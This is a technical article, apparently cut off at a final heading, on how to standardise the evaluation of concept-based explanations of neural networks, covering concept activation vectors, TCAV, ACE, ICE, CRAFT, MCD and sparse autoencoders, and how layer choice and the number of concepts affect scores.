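# How to standardise the evaluation of concept-based explanations: metrics, experimental settings and test samples

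## What concept-based explanations are and why their scores do not compare

Concept-based explanations describe what a trained neural network has learned, or why it made a particular prediction, in units that a person can recognise, such as stripes, a car wheel or a grumble in a film review. They belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models intelligible to the people who build and use them. Most older methods are feature attributions, which for an image classifier usually means a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess what it is. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network classified as a shovel. Its concept-based explanation traces the mistake to "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in pictures of shovels.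 The method itself produces only groups of similar image crops, and the names are a human interpretation of those groups.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a concept. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) sorts the concepts in the literature into four types: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples, prototypes (training examples or pieces of them), and short texts describing a class. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) by default counts anything that natural language can describe as a concept. A cluster of similar image patches that nobody can describe is a concept in the first paper but not in the second, so the choice of definition affects what an evaluation should reward.

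### Cutting the network in two

Nearly every method starts by cutting the network at some layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, write the first part as Φ, which maps an input x to the layer's activations, and the second as h, which maps those activations to the output. The whole model is then f(x) = h(Φ(x)). (Letters vary between papers. Some authors use h for the first part, which makes formulas easy to misread.)

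The layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per unit, so each input becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, the activations also preserve the rough layout of the picture. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, produces a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each point. One picture therefore yields 49 vectors, each describing a different square of the image, and these squares overlap.

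### Training a concept activation vector

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in that space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it together with a procedure for finding one. An analyst interested in stripes collects pictures of striped things as positive examples and random pictures as negative ones. She runs both sets through Φ and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier learns a vector v and an offset b by minimising

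Σⱼ L(yⱼ, v · Φ(xⱼ) + b),

where yⱼ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and L is a penalty for wrong answers. The points at which v · Φ(x) + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector v stands at right angles to that boundary, and after rescaling to length one it is the CAV.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Striped pictures cluster tightly around the activations (4, 5) and random pictures around (1, 1). A classifier that puts its boundary midway between the clusters gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8), so the concept is spread across both units. To get a new picture's concept score, we multiply each of its activations by the corresponding number in the CAV and add the results. A picture at (2, 1) scores 2, and one at (5, 5) scores 7.

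The procedure needs little data. Kim and colleagues obtained some results with 30 images from a search engine. However, it produces a CAV even when random pictures replace the striped ones. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random negatives, and keep a concept only if its measured effect on the class is consistent across runs. A CAV that passes this test may still represent something other than its label. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

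### How the main families find concepts

Supervised methods test concepts that people have labelled, and the simplest of them looks for a concept in a single unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with the labelled regions. The score is the area the two share divided by the area either covers, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit scoring above 0.04 counts as a detector for its best-matching concept, and a layer's score is the number of distinct concepts its units detect, called "unique detectors". The threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each clear it with eight pixels in common, but Bau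 and colleagues report that changing it alters the counts and not the ranking of networks.

It remains unclear whether single units are the right place to look for concepts. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, even though the rest of the network could be adjusted to keep every prediction the same. Interpretable concepts therefore align with individual units more often than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues still call the single-unit view overly simplistic because networks also spread information across many units. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues built on the CAV, allows for concepts spread across units. It requires a person to think of a concept and supply examples. It then scores the concept by the share of a class's images whose score for that class rises when their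 activations shift slightly along the CAV.

Unsupervised methods look for concepts in the activations themselves. The one that set the pattern is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), from Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take images of the class (50 in the original experiments) and cut each into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
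2. Resize every segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Cluster the segments by the distance between their activations and discard the outliers. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and forms a cluster. Grass that appears in only one of them goes.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and rank the concepts by TCAV score.

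ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball" when applied to Inception-V3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked through 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, objected that ACE's clusters cannot be turned back into a prediction, so nobody can say how much information the discarded segments held. Their method, ICE, replaces clustering with matrix factorisation. It stacks the activation vectors from every image position into a matrix V and approximates V by the product of two non-negative matrices, S and P. Each row of P is a concept direction, and S records how strongly each concept appears at each position. Since SP has the same shape as V, it can go into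 the second half of the network, and the resulting prediction can be compared with the original.

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, factorises the activations of image crops in a similar way. Its main addition addresses the need in ACE and ICE to choose a layer in advance. When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

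A concept may also need more than one direction. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, arrange the options from most to least constrained: single units, directions at right angles to each other, arbitrary directions, and subspaces spanned by several directions. MCD takes the last option, grouping activation vectors that lie in a common subspace and finding a small set of basis vectors for each group. They report that fewer of these concepts are needed to cover a given share of the prediction. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, pointed out that the MCD paper did not measure whether people could understand the subspaces. Their variant, HU-MCD, takes its candidate regions from Segment Anything, a general-purpose image segmentation model, so that concepts follow the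 outlines of objects.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most recent family. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large set, often thousands. Researchers first used SAEs on language models, and in 2024 Lee and colleagues still listed their use in vision as a proposal. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies them to images and compares their output with that of HU-MCD. HU-MCD typically finds "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while the SAE has separate features for commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and even for landing and flying. The comparison rests on examples and comes from a paper that uses SAEs, but it does show how much "concepts" can differ in number and level of detail.

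All of these methods explain an existing model. Designers of a concept bottleneck model instead create a layer whose units stand for named concepts and train the network to predict its output from those units, which usually requires concept labels for the training data. Scores for these models do not belong in the same comparison, because the concepts are built into the computation and there is no separate explanation to check against the model. The units may still not mean what their names suggest. Poeta and colleagues review several studies of "leakage", in which concept units come to carry extra information about the task.

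### What a good explanation has to achieve

Ghorbani and colleagues proposed three desiderata in 2019, and later work has largely kept their terms. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept make sense on its own and that different people see the same meaning in it. Coherency requires that examples of a concept resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept be necessary for predicting the class correctly. They offered the list as a starting point, and their own method fits the importance requirement only loosely, because TCAV measures whether a small push towards the concept raises the class score, which is a weaker condition than necessity.

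Yeh and colleagues added completeness, which measures how much of the model's output can be recovered from the concept scores alone. They argued that someone might find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still have little idea how the model reaches its predictions, because the concepts it relies on most are missing from the list. Completeness does not replace the other desiderata because, as Yeh and colleagues note, a highly complete set of concepts might make no sense to anyone.

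Much of this literature uses the word "sufficient", which has at least three senses. Yeh and colleagues use it in the statistical sense, in which concept scores are a sufficient statistic for the output if, once the scores are known, the original input doesn't help predict the output any further. Their example is a model that reports whether an odd number of its m independent on-off features are on. All m features together determine the output, but if even one is unknown, the output can't be predicted better than by chance.

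Ghorbani and colleagues use "sufficient" for a test on images. Their "smallest sufficient concepts" are the smallest set of concepts whose presence is enough for the model to predict the class, while their "smallest destroying concepts" are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. A patch of zebra skin may be enough for a network to predict "zebra", but a score for zebra skin would not necessarily allow anyone to work out the network's predictions for pictures of other animals.

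In the everyday sense, which is broader than either, an explanation is sufficient if it is good enough for its purpose. Any measure of meaningfulness, completeness or importance is a sufficiency metric in that sense, but a high score on one does not justify any claim about the others.

### Every method with its own measure

In principle researchers could by now have ranked these methods on common measures. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that the authors of each new unsupervised method had instead evaluated it with a new measure of faithfulness, meaning agreement between the explanation and what the model computes, and that nobody had compared the measures with each other. Condensed from their survey, the differences look like this:

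| Method | What the evaluators do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Paint the concept's pixels grey | Class accuracy |
| MCD | Fill in the concept's pixels from their surroundings | Class accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Mask the pixels so that the network ignores them | Class accuracy |
| CRAFT | Set the concept's score to zero inside the network | Change in the class's raw score |
| ICE | Rebuild the activations from the concept scores | Error in the class's raw score; share of labels unchanged |
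| Yeh and colleagues' method | Rebuild the activations with an extra trained network | Accuracy compared with the original model's |

Even scores with the same name can measure different things. MCD also has a "completeness" score, but Grobrügge and colleagues observe that it is calculated directly from the model's parameters and differs from the one Yeh and colleagues defined.

The choice of measure can change which method wins. Grobrügge and colleagues reported that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD in a deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja, using their own measure, found this true only when both methods extract few concepts. With more concepts, MCD was more faithful. In the same benchmark, with five concepts per class, explanations from ICE and an SAE led to the model's own top label at nearly the same rate, for 98.9% and 99.2% of images respectively. But when compared on the probabilities for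 all classes, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, ICE's error was 0.628 and the SAE's was 0.195. Kumar and Ahuja have added another measure to the field and have an interest in promoting it, but label agreement and probability error give different results here whether or not theirs is accepted as the standard.

Experiments with people are no more uniform. Some ask participants to spot the odd image out, while others ask them to name a concept or match it to a highlighted region. Poeta and colleagues list the lack of standardised protocols among the reasons these results are hard to reproduce or compare.

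### A running example, and the choices to fix

Suppose an image classifier has 50 classes and 90% accuracy, much like the animal classifier that Yeh and colleagues used, and its test images are divided equally among the classes. It labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, where random guessing would get 20. An explanation of the whole classifier contains 500 concepts with ICE's customary 10 per class, and 1,250 with the 25 per class customary for ACE and CRAFT. Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 concepts for all the classes of their classifier together, and 53 remained after they removed near-duplicates. If three teams each reported a score of 0.8 for these three explanations, the scores would apply to explanations that differ more than twentyfold in size, and the teams might also have measured different things.

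A protocol for evaluating explanations of this classifier has to settle:

- the layer at which to cut the network
- the number of units to explain there, and the number of concepts to extract
- the probe dataset, meaning the inputs used to find or label the concepts
- the classes, held-out images and concepts that receive a score
- how to measure meaningfulness, completeness and importance, and whether the explanation helps a person predict the model's outputs
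- which checks a metric must itself pass, such as giving a worse score to a random explanation

These choices constrain each other. Kumar and Ahuja's measure applies only at the final layer because it assumes the concepts feed into the output linearly. ICE and CRAFT need non-negative activations, so Kumar and Ahuja left both methods out of their comparison on a vision transformer, whose activations can be negative.

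## Choosing the layer

Evaluators who analyse different layers of the same network will find different concepts, and they can reach opposite conclusions about whether a given concept matters to a class. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator names the layer and explains why they chose it.

### What changes with depth

An activation vector's receptive field is the square of the picture that the vector describes, and in a convolutional network it grows from layer to layer. For the VGG-16 layer in the earlier example, Yeh and colleagues put it at 164 × 164 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, a little over half the area. A vector there can cover an animal's whole head. Close to the input, a vector covers only a few pixels and can represent little more than a colour or an edge. Later layers tend to hold larger and more abstract concepts, although results on transformers suggest that the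 receptive field is not the only reason.

The path from the layer to the output changes too. In a typical image classifier, little more than a weighted sum follows the last layer, while earlier layers still have non-linear steps ahead of them. SURF, the faithfulness measure of Kumar and Ahuja, works only where a weighted sum is all that remains. TCAV is unreliable there, because a push along the CAV changes the class score by the same amount for every picture. Suppose the score for a class is three times the first unit minus twice the second. A push along the CAV from the earlier two-unit example, (0.6, 0.8), raises every picture's score by 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2 per unit of push, so the TCAV score is 1. If retraining moves the CAV slightly, to (0.5, 0.87), the change becomes −0.24 and the TCAV score drops to 0. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave such layers out of their TCAV tests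 in *Explaining Explainability* for this reason. An evaluator who wants to use both measures therefore needs at least two layers.

### How published work has chosen

Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 for ACE and chose "mixed_8" as the best trade-off between earlier layers, which are better at matching textures and colours, and later ones, which are better at matching objects. They cite the original TCAV work for this pattern. The reason is sensible, but they chose the layer for how well it grouped similar segments. They then asked people whether the segments in a group were similar, so their results on that question come from a layer picked to do well on it.

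Yeh and colleagues start at the layer nearest the output and move back until they reach one that the user is happy with. This freedom may suit someone exploring her own model, but it is a problem when comparing methods, because "happy" is undefined and the user has already seen some concepts by the time she stops.

Recent benchmarks mostly use a fixed layer at or near the end of the network. Kumar and Ahuja follow earlier work and use the final layer for all seven methods they compare. They note a growing interest in intermediate layers but leave extending SURF to those layers for future work. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of extracting concepts from language models that classify texts. It always uses the second-to-last block in models that generate text, and the last layer before the classification head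 in encoder models such as BERT.

The layer can also vary within one paper. *CE-FAM* (2025) represents a concept by combining several activation maps, normally drawn from all layers. In one test on labelled objects, it uses only the final layer, because earlier work had found that concepts tied to the model's classes show up strongly there. This reason is better than most because it predates the experiment, but only the all-layer score on the same images would show how much the choice of layer affected the result.

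### Which layer of AlexNet is the most interpretable?

The answer depends on what we divide by. AlexNet is an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and Bau and colleagues examined a copy trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million pictures of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. To decide which units were interpretable, three raters each wrote a short phrase for a unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Raters then judged whether the most common or most confident phrase was valid. In the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also give the kind of concept each unit represents. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

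| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Share of the layer | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
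| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Conv4 has more interpretable units than conv5 (258 against 194), but they make up a smaller proportion of the layer (67% against 76%) because conv4 has 50% more units in total. The ranking also reverses for object units alone. Conv4 has more of them (127 against 114), but they make up 33% of its units, compared with 45% in conv5. The count measures how much interpretable material a layer offers, and the proportion measures how likely a randomly chosen unit is to be interpretable. An author who reports only one of them determines which layer looks better, perhaps without noticing, so a protocol should require both the count and the size of the layer.

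The mix of concepts changes more than the totals do. Colours account for 63% of the interpretable units in conv1 and 6% in conv5, while objects go from 4% to 59%. Textures peak at conv4 and then drop sharply. Conv4 is therefore a reasonable choice for studying whether a classifier relies on texture, and conv5 for studying whole scenes.

Part of the apparent improvement with depth comes from how the layers are evaluated. Raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's automatic labels at conv1 and 71% at conv5, but 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. Bau and colleagues explain that the colours and textures in Broden, their labelled dataset, could describe only a minority of conv1 units well. A layer can therefore score badly because the dataset lacks labels for what the layer's units detect.

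### Transformers and language models

In vision transformers, simple concepts appear in earlier layers than complex ones, although the receptive field gives no reason for this order, since every position can draw on the whole picture from the first layer. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labels the neurons of four vision transformers that share an architecture of 12 blocks, with 768 neurons examined in each, but were trained differently. It uses CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron whichever of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that activate it most. Colours dominate the first layer and have almost disappeared by the last, while objects, animals and plants take over in the later layers.

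The number of distinct concepts starts below 100 and roughly doubles by the late layers. Early layers have as many labelled neurons as late ones, but many share a label. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons are labelled "green". The pattern also depends on the training method. In DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, the number of concepts dips slightly across the early layers and then jumps in the last layer, so a comparison that left out the last layer would miss much of the increase.

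Dorszewski and colleagues normalise differently, keeping only the neurons whose label fits better than the average for their layer. This leaves about 310 to 330 neurons in each transformer layer, which makes the counts of distinct concepts comparable. However, the number of labelled neurons can't be used to judge whether one layer is more interpretable than another, because the threshold is relative to each layer's own average. In ResNet-50, the convolutional network used for comparison, the same rule keeps 32 of 64 neurons in the first layer examined and 893 of 2,048 in the last, so a raw count there would mostly reflect layer size.

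This still leaves open where to cut a transformer, because plausible reasons lead to different layers. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) takes its concept vectors for vision transformers from an intermediate layer, citing earlier work that says such layers balance spatial detail against abstraction. Le Bail and colleagues cut their text-generating models near the end because they want representations that take in the whole sentence.

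Le Bail and colleagues also tested their own method, ClassifSAE, at every layer, which is less common. ClassifSAE trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier, which is trained to reproduce the language model's label. They applied it to Pythia-1B sorting news articles by topic and to GPT-J detecting offensive tweets, retraining it for each layer. They measured recovery accuracy, the share of texts that keep their predicted label when the concept-based reconstruction replaces the original activations. They also measured the similarity between sentences that activate the same concept, using a separate sentence encoder.

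Recovery accuracy rises with depth in both models, apart from a small dip in the middle of GPT-J. Similarity also generally improves in the upper layers, but it rises slightly at the very beginning of Pythia and has local peaks in the middle layers of GPT-J, near the dip in recovery accuracy. Choosing a GPT-J layer by similarity alone could therefore mean picking one where recovery accuracy dips.

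Results from two models and one method are limited evidence for a general conclusion. ClassifSAE also uses only the activations of the token just before the label, which in early layers do not yet contain information from the rest of the sentence. The decline may therefore be due as much to the choice of token as to where the model represents concepts.

### One concept at two layers

The differences between layers described so far affect which concepts an evaluator finds. A supervised method seems to avoid this problem, because the analyst supplies the concept and can train a CAV for "striped" at any layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether two such vectors, trained on the same examples at different layers, have the same effect on the model.

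Their definition runs as follows. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂.

Adding the first vector to the activations at the earlier layer must change the activations at the later layer by exactly the second vector. The consistency error is the length of the difference between the actual change and the second vector, and an error of zero means that the vectors are interchangeable.

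There is a mathematical reason to expect failure. Many networks contain ReLU steps, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose we add 2 to a unit's value before the ReLU. If the value was 1, the output rises by 2, from 1 to 3. If it was −1, the output rises by 1, from 0 to 1. If it was −5, the output stays at 0. One fixed vector at the later layer can't reproduce all three effects. More generally, Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires f to be a linear map plus, at most, a function that repeats with period v₁. They think a trained network is unlikely to take that form.

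A proof that the error is not exactly zero leaves open whether it is large enough to matter, so they also measured it, using "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For a given CAV at the earlier layer they compared several candidates at the later one:

- an ordinary CAV for stripes, trained at the later layer
- a vector optimised by gradient descent to make the error as small as possible
- the earlier CAV itself, passed through f
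- CAVs trained on random images, and directions drawn at random

The optimised vector had a lower error than the ordinary CAV, but apparently no vector at the later layer could bring the error to zero. The random vectors had a higher error than the ordinary CAV, so the two stripe vectors have something in common. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that they capture different components of the same concept. When they generated images to match their CAVs for "car", the earlier layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones produced recognisable sections of cars.

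TCAV scores for the same concept and class can conflict between layers. One of the paper's tests uses Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures containing coloured, textured shapes, in which combinations of those properties define the classes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" has a positive influence at the network's fourth layer and a negative one at the fifth. The CAVs themselves were good, with classifiers that recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at each layer tested. Crosses play no part in the definition of that class, so the positive score is suspect, but nobody would know the class definitions used by an ordinary photograph classifier. In the ResNet-50, scores at a late layer indicate that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores at earlier layers suggest that these classes are not sensitive to stripes, even though the concept classifiers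 were over 96% accurate at every layer tested. High accuracy shows that a layer contains the concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept's measured effect will be consistent across layers.

To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the share of layers that score above random CAVs. They convert this share to a scale on which 1 means that all layers fall on the same side and 0 means an even split. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the ResNet-50, where they tested 16 concepts on six classes across eight late layers. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in the ResNet-50, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or lower.

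These figures probably make TCAV look slightly more consistent across layers than it is. The scale uses only the direction of statistically significant scores, so a case like "tiger", where some layers show an effect and others show none, may not count as a disagreement. All eight layers also come from the later part of the network. Still, most conclusions about direction held across those layers, so the exceptions are worth identifying but do not justify abandoning the method. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend training CAVs at several layers. Reporting each layer's score is better than averaging them, because if the vectors capture different components of the concept, the average describes none of those components.

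### Three rules and what they cost

The simplest rule is to use one fixed layer for everyone. This takes little compute and prevents authors from choosing the layer that favours their method. If the fixed layer is the final one, SURF can also be used. However, the rule hides disagreements like the one over tigers, and methods designed for earlier layers are not tested where they are supposed to work.

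Testing at a fixed set of relative depths, say half, three-quarters and the end of the network, catches many such disagreements for a few times the computation. Relative depths also carry over between a 12-block transformer and a much deeper model, unlike layer numbers. The rounding rule and the definition of "the end" need to be fixed in advance. Half of AlexNet's five convolutional layers is two and a half, and rounding down gives a layer with 49% interpretable units while rounding up gives one with 64%. For TCAV, "the end" has to mean the last layer that still has a non-linear step after it. Layers at the same relative depth can still differ in content between models, as DINOv2's late jump shows.

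Running a method on every layer removes the need to choose one, but the training time depends heavily on the method. Le Bail and colleagues timed the training of ClassifSAE and a competing method, HI-Concept, on one news dataset, using a single A100 processor and the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. That model has 32 layers, so multiplying their times for one layer by 32 gives the following totals.

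| Rule | Layers | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layer | 1 | 14 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| Three relative depths | 3 | 42 minutes | more than 4 hours |
| Full sweep | 32 | 7.5 hours | more than 44 hours |

HI-Concept's totals are minimums because training it requires running all the language model's layers after the chosen one, and there are more of these when the chosen layer is earlier. Human studies scale worse than either method, since even AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional units to rate.

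Sweeping across layers also tempts analysts to report only the best one. If an analyst tests a meaningless concept at 12 layers and counts any p-value below 0.01 as a success, the threshold Nicolson and colleagues use, the chance of at least one false success is about 11% when the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true chance will be lower, but still above 1%. Authors can avoid this bias by publishing the results for every layer, or by choosing the layer on one set of samples and scoring it on another.

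Choosing layers at relative depths, plus the final layer, looks like the best option for most comparisons. In the 50-class animal classifier example, the evaluators would write down three or four layers before extracting any concepts, use the final one for SURF and the others for TCAV, and publish every result. They could still drop a layer where the concept is barely present. Nicolson and colleagues do this when a concept classifier's accuracy on held-out examples falls below 90%, a criterion that doesn't depend on the TCAV score. The evidence supports fixing the rule this way, though it doesn't yet show that one depth is correct for every network.

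Readers can rarely prove that an author chose a layer after seeing the results, but some signs should make them suspicious. The clearest is an oddly specific layer with no reason given, or with "best results" as the reason and no results for neighbouring layers. Another is a layer that changes between datasets or models without a stated rule. Readers can also check whether the competing methods ran at the layer their original papers recommend or at one tuned for the new method, and whether the samples used to pick the layer were also used to compute the final score. If code is available, the quickest test is to rerun the evaluation one layer earlier and one layer later. The ranking of methods deserves more trust if it stays the same at all three layers.

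## Choosing the number of units and the number of concepts

"Width" can mean the number of units in the explained layer, which the model's designers have fixed, or the number of concepts the method extracts, which the evaluator can set to almost anything. Both numbers affect the score, but for different reasons, so a protocol needs a separate rule for each.

### What happens when a layer gets wider

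Comparing the layers of an existing network can't isolate the effect of width, because the layers also differ in depth. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened conv5 from 256 units to 768, and averaged each unit's activations over the picture before the final classification. In a second version, they also tripled the width of every earlier convolutional layer except the first. They trained both versions on Places365, which has 1.6 million pictures of 365 kinds of scene. One version was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, and the other was about half a point more accurate. Conv5 nevertheless had many more unique detectors, the distinct concepts that Network Dissection finds in a layer. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number.

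Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it classify scenes. The counting method could also produce this ceiling, since a unit does not raise the count if another unit already detects the same concept or if Broden has no label for what it detects. The first increase is hard to attribute to width alone, because the widened networks also lack the fully connected layers. Their conv5 layer feeds the output almost directly, which might encourage interpretable units at any width.

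The choice between a count and a proportion also affects comparisons between models. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first and AlexNet last among five architectures by number of unique detectors, but VGG comes first when they divide by the number of units. They prefer the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer. If a layer triples in size and its number of unique detectors doubles, the proportion falls by a third even though the layer represents more concepts.

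### Correcting for luck

Some of the extra detectors in a wide layer may match their labels by chance. Network Dissection compares every unit with up to 1,197 labels and accepts a small overlap, so each additional unit is another chance for a meaningless match. Suppose, using invented figures, that a random unit has a 5% chance of matching some label, and that only 20 labels are easy enough to match by chance. A layer of 256 units would then have about 9 distinct detectors by chance alone, a layer of 768 would have 17, and a layer of 2,048 would have all 20. Chance matches can therefore produce the same steep rise and plateau as the experiment.

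The random rotation described earlier offers a correction, because it mixes the units without changing the layer's width or information. About a fifth of the unique detectors remained after rotation, so that part of the count did not depend on the original units. An evaluator could rotate the layer at each width, ideally several times, and report how far the real count exceeds the rotated one. If widening a layer raised its count from 60 detectors to 100, and the rotated counts were 12 and 30, the corrected gain would be 22 instead of 40.

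This correction is probably too strict, because a random mixture can respond to a real concept. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated detector for heads whose top images look consistent, although its overlap with the labels is lower across the whole dataset. Pairing each unit's activations with the labels of a different image would give a better estimate of chance matches, because it breaks any real connection between activations and labels. Zhou and colleagues rotated only networks of the standard width, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 256 to 768 units would remain after either correction.

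### How many concepts to extract

The number of concepts is easier to change, and most authors have simply picked one. Kumar and Ahuja call the customary 10 or 25 concepts per class arbitrary. To see what difference the number makes, they refitted seven methods with more and more concepts on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. They scored each explanation with SURF, which predicts the model's outputs from a weighted sum of the concept scores. The curves fall into three groups:

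- CRAFT, ICE, the method of Yeh and colleagues, and CDISCO (which finds concepts by singular value decomposition) improve only marginally or get worse on at least one of SURF's two error measures.
- The SAE improves at first and then oscillates.
- MCD and HU-MCD improve steadily and then level off.

The first group is surprising, because more concepts should capture more of the model. Kumar and Ahuja's general explanation for poor scores may apply here. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit badly when the same explanation is used to score other images. Adding ten concepts learned from zebra images may do little to help predict the zebra score of a car image. MCD and HU-MCD have the same limitation, but each of their concepts is a whole subspace and covers more of the activations.

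The curves of these two methods also cross, which is the reversal mentioned earlier. At five concepts per class, HU-MCD still has the lower error on class probabilities, 0.384 against 0.426. Two careful teams could publish opposite rankings if one tested few concepts and the other tested many.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest setting the number of concepts at the point where a curve levels off. This is better than using a default, but only two of the seven methods have a clear plateau, and someone still has to decide how flat the curve must be. A protocol could specify the smallest number at which doubling the concepts lowers the error by less than, say, 0.01. The curves also come from one network and one task, so the plateau may occur at a different number of concepts for another model.

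A large number of extracted concepts need not mean a long explanation. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts on text classifiers, judging explanations by how well a language model could use them to predict a classifier's outputs. The best number was often very high. They attribute this to showing only the concepts above an importance threshold, so a method could extract 500 and display far fewer. They tuned the number separately for each dataset and method, using two sets of 40 samples, so their ranking compares methods at their best settings, not with the same number of concepts. Some runs with large numbers timed out for two of the five methods. One of the two, non-negative matrix factorisation (the technique behind ICE and CRAFT), still came first overall.

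The quality of the concepts can fall while accuracy stays the same. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, varied the number of concepts from 10 to 50 in ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns concepts during training and bases its predictions on them. Classification performance hardly changed, but above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart. Even at 20, the researchers were confident only that over half of the concepts had a clear meaning. They also used 20 concepts for every competing method. This may favour ECO-Concept, which does best on most measures with 20, because that number may not suit the other methods.

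An algorithm can also choose the number of concepts. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) does this for networks that classify time series, such as the vibrations of a machine bearing. It divides the activations into 50 small clusters, merges these in stages, and keeps the number of concepts with the best average silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Across five public datasets, the number it chose ranged from two to five, so no single default would have matched its choice on all of them.

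Automatic selection still depends on a setting, the number of small clusters. Holzapfel and colleagues varied this number from 11 to 3,200 and found that it explained about 1% of the variance in the number of concepts chosen. In a variant that replaces the silhouette score with density-based clustering, it explained 42%, so the user's choices can matter even when selection is automatic.

The random seed explained 70% of the variance in how well the concepts matched known patterns in synthetic data, compared with 2% for the number of small clusters. The seed also affected how the networks were trained, so some of this variation comes from the models rather than the extraction. Even so, a difference between 10 and 20 concepts in a single run could easily be noise.

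In their comparison with other methods, they ran the fixed-number methods with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 concepts and reported the number with the best matching score. Matching was also one of the two scores in the final comparison, so this selection favours the competing methods. The problem would be more serious if researchers had done this for their own new method.

### How many concepts people can use

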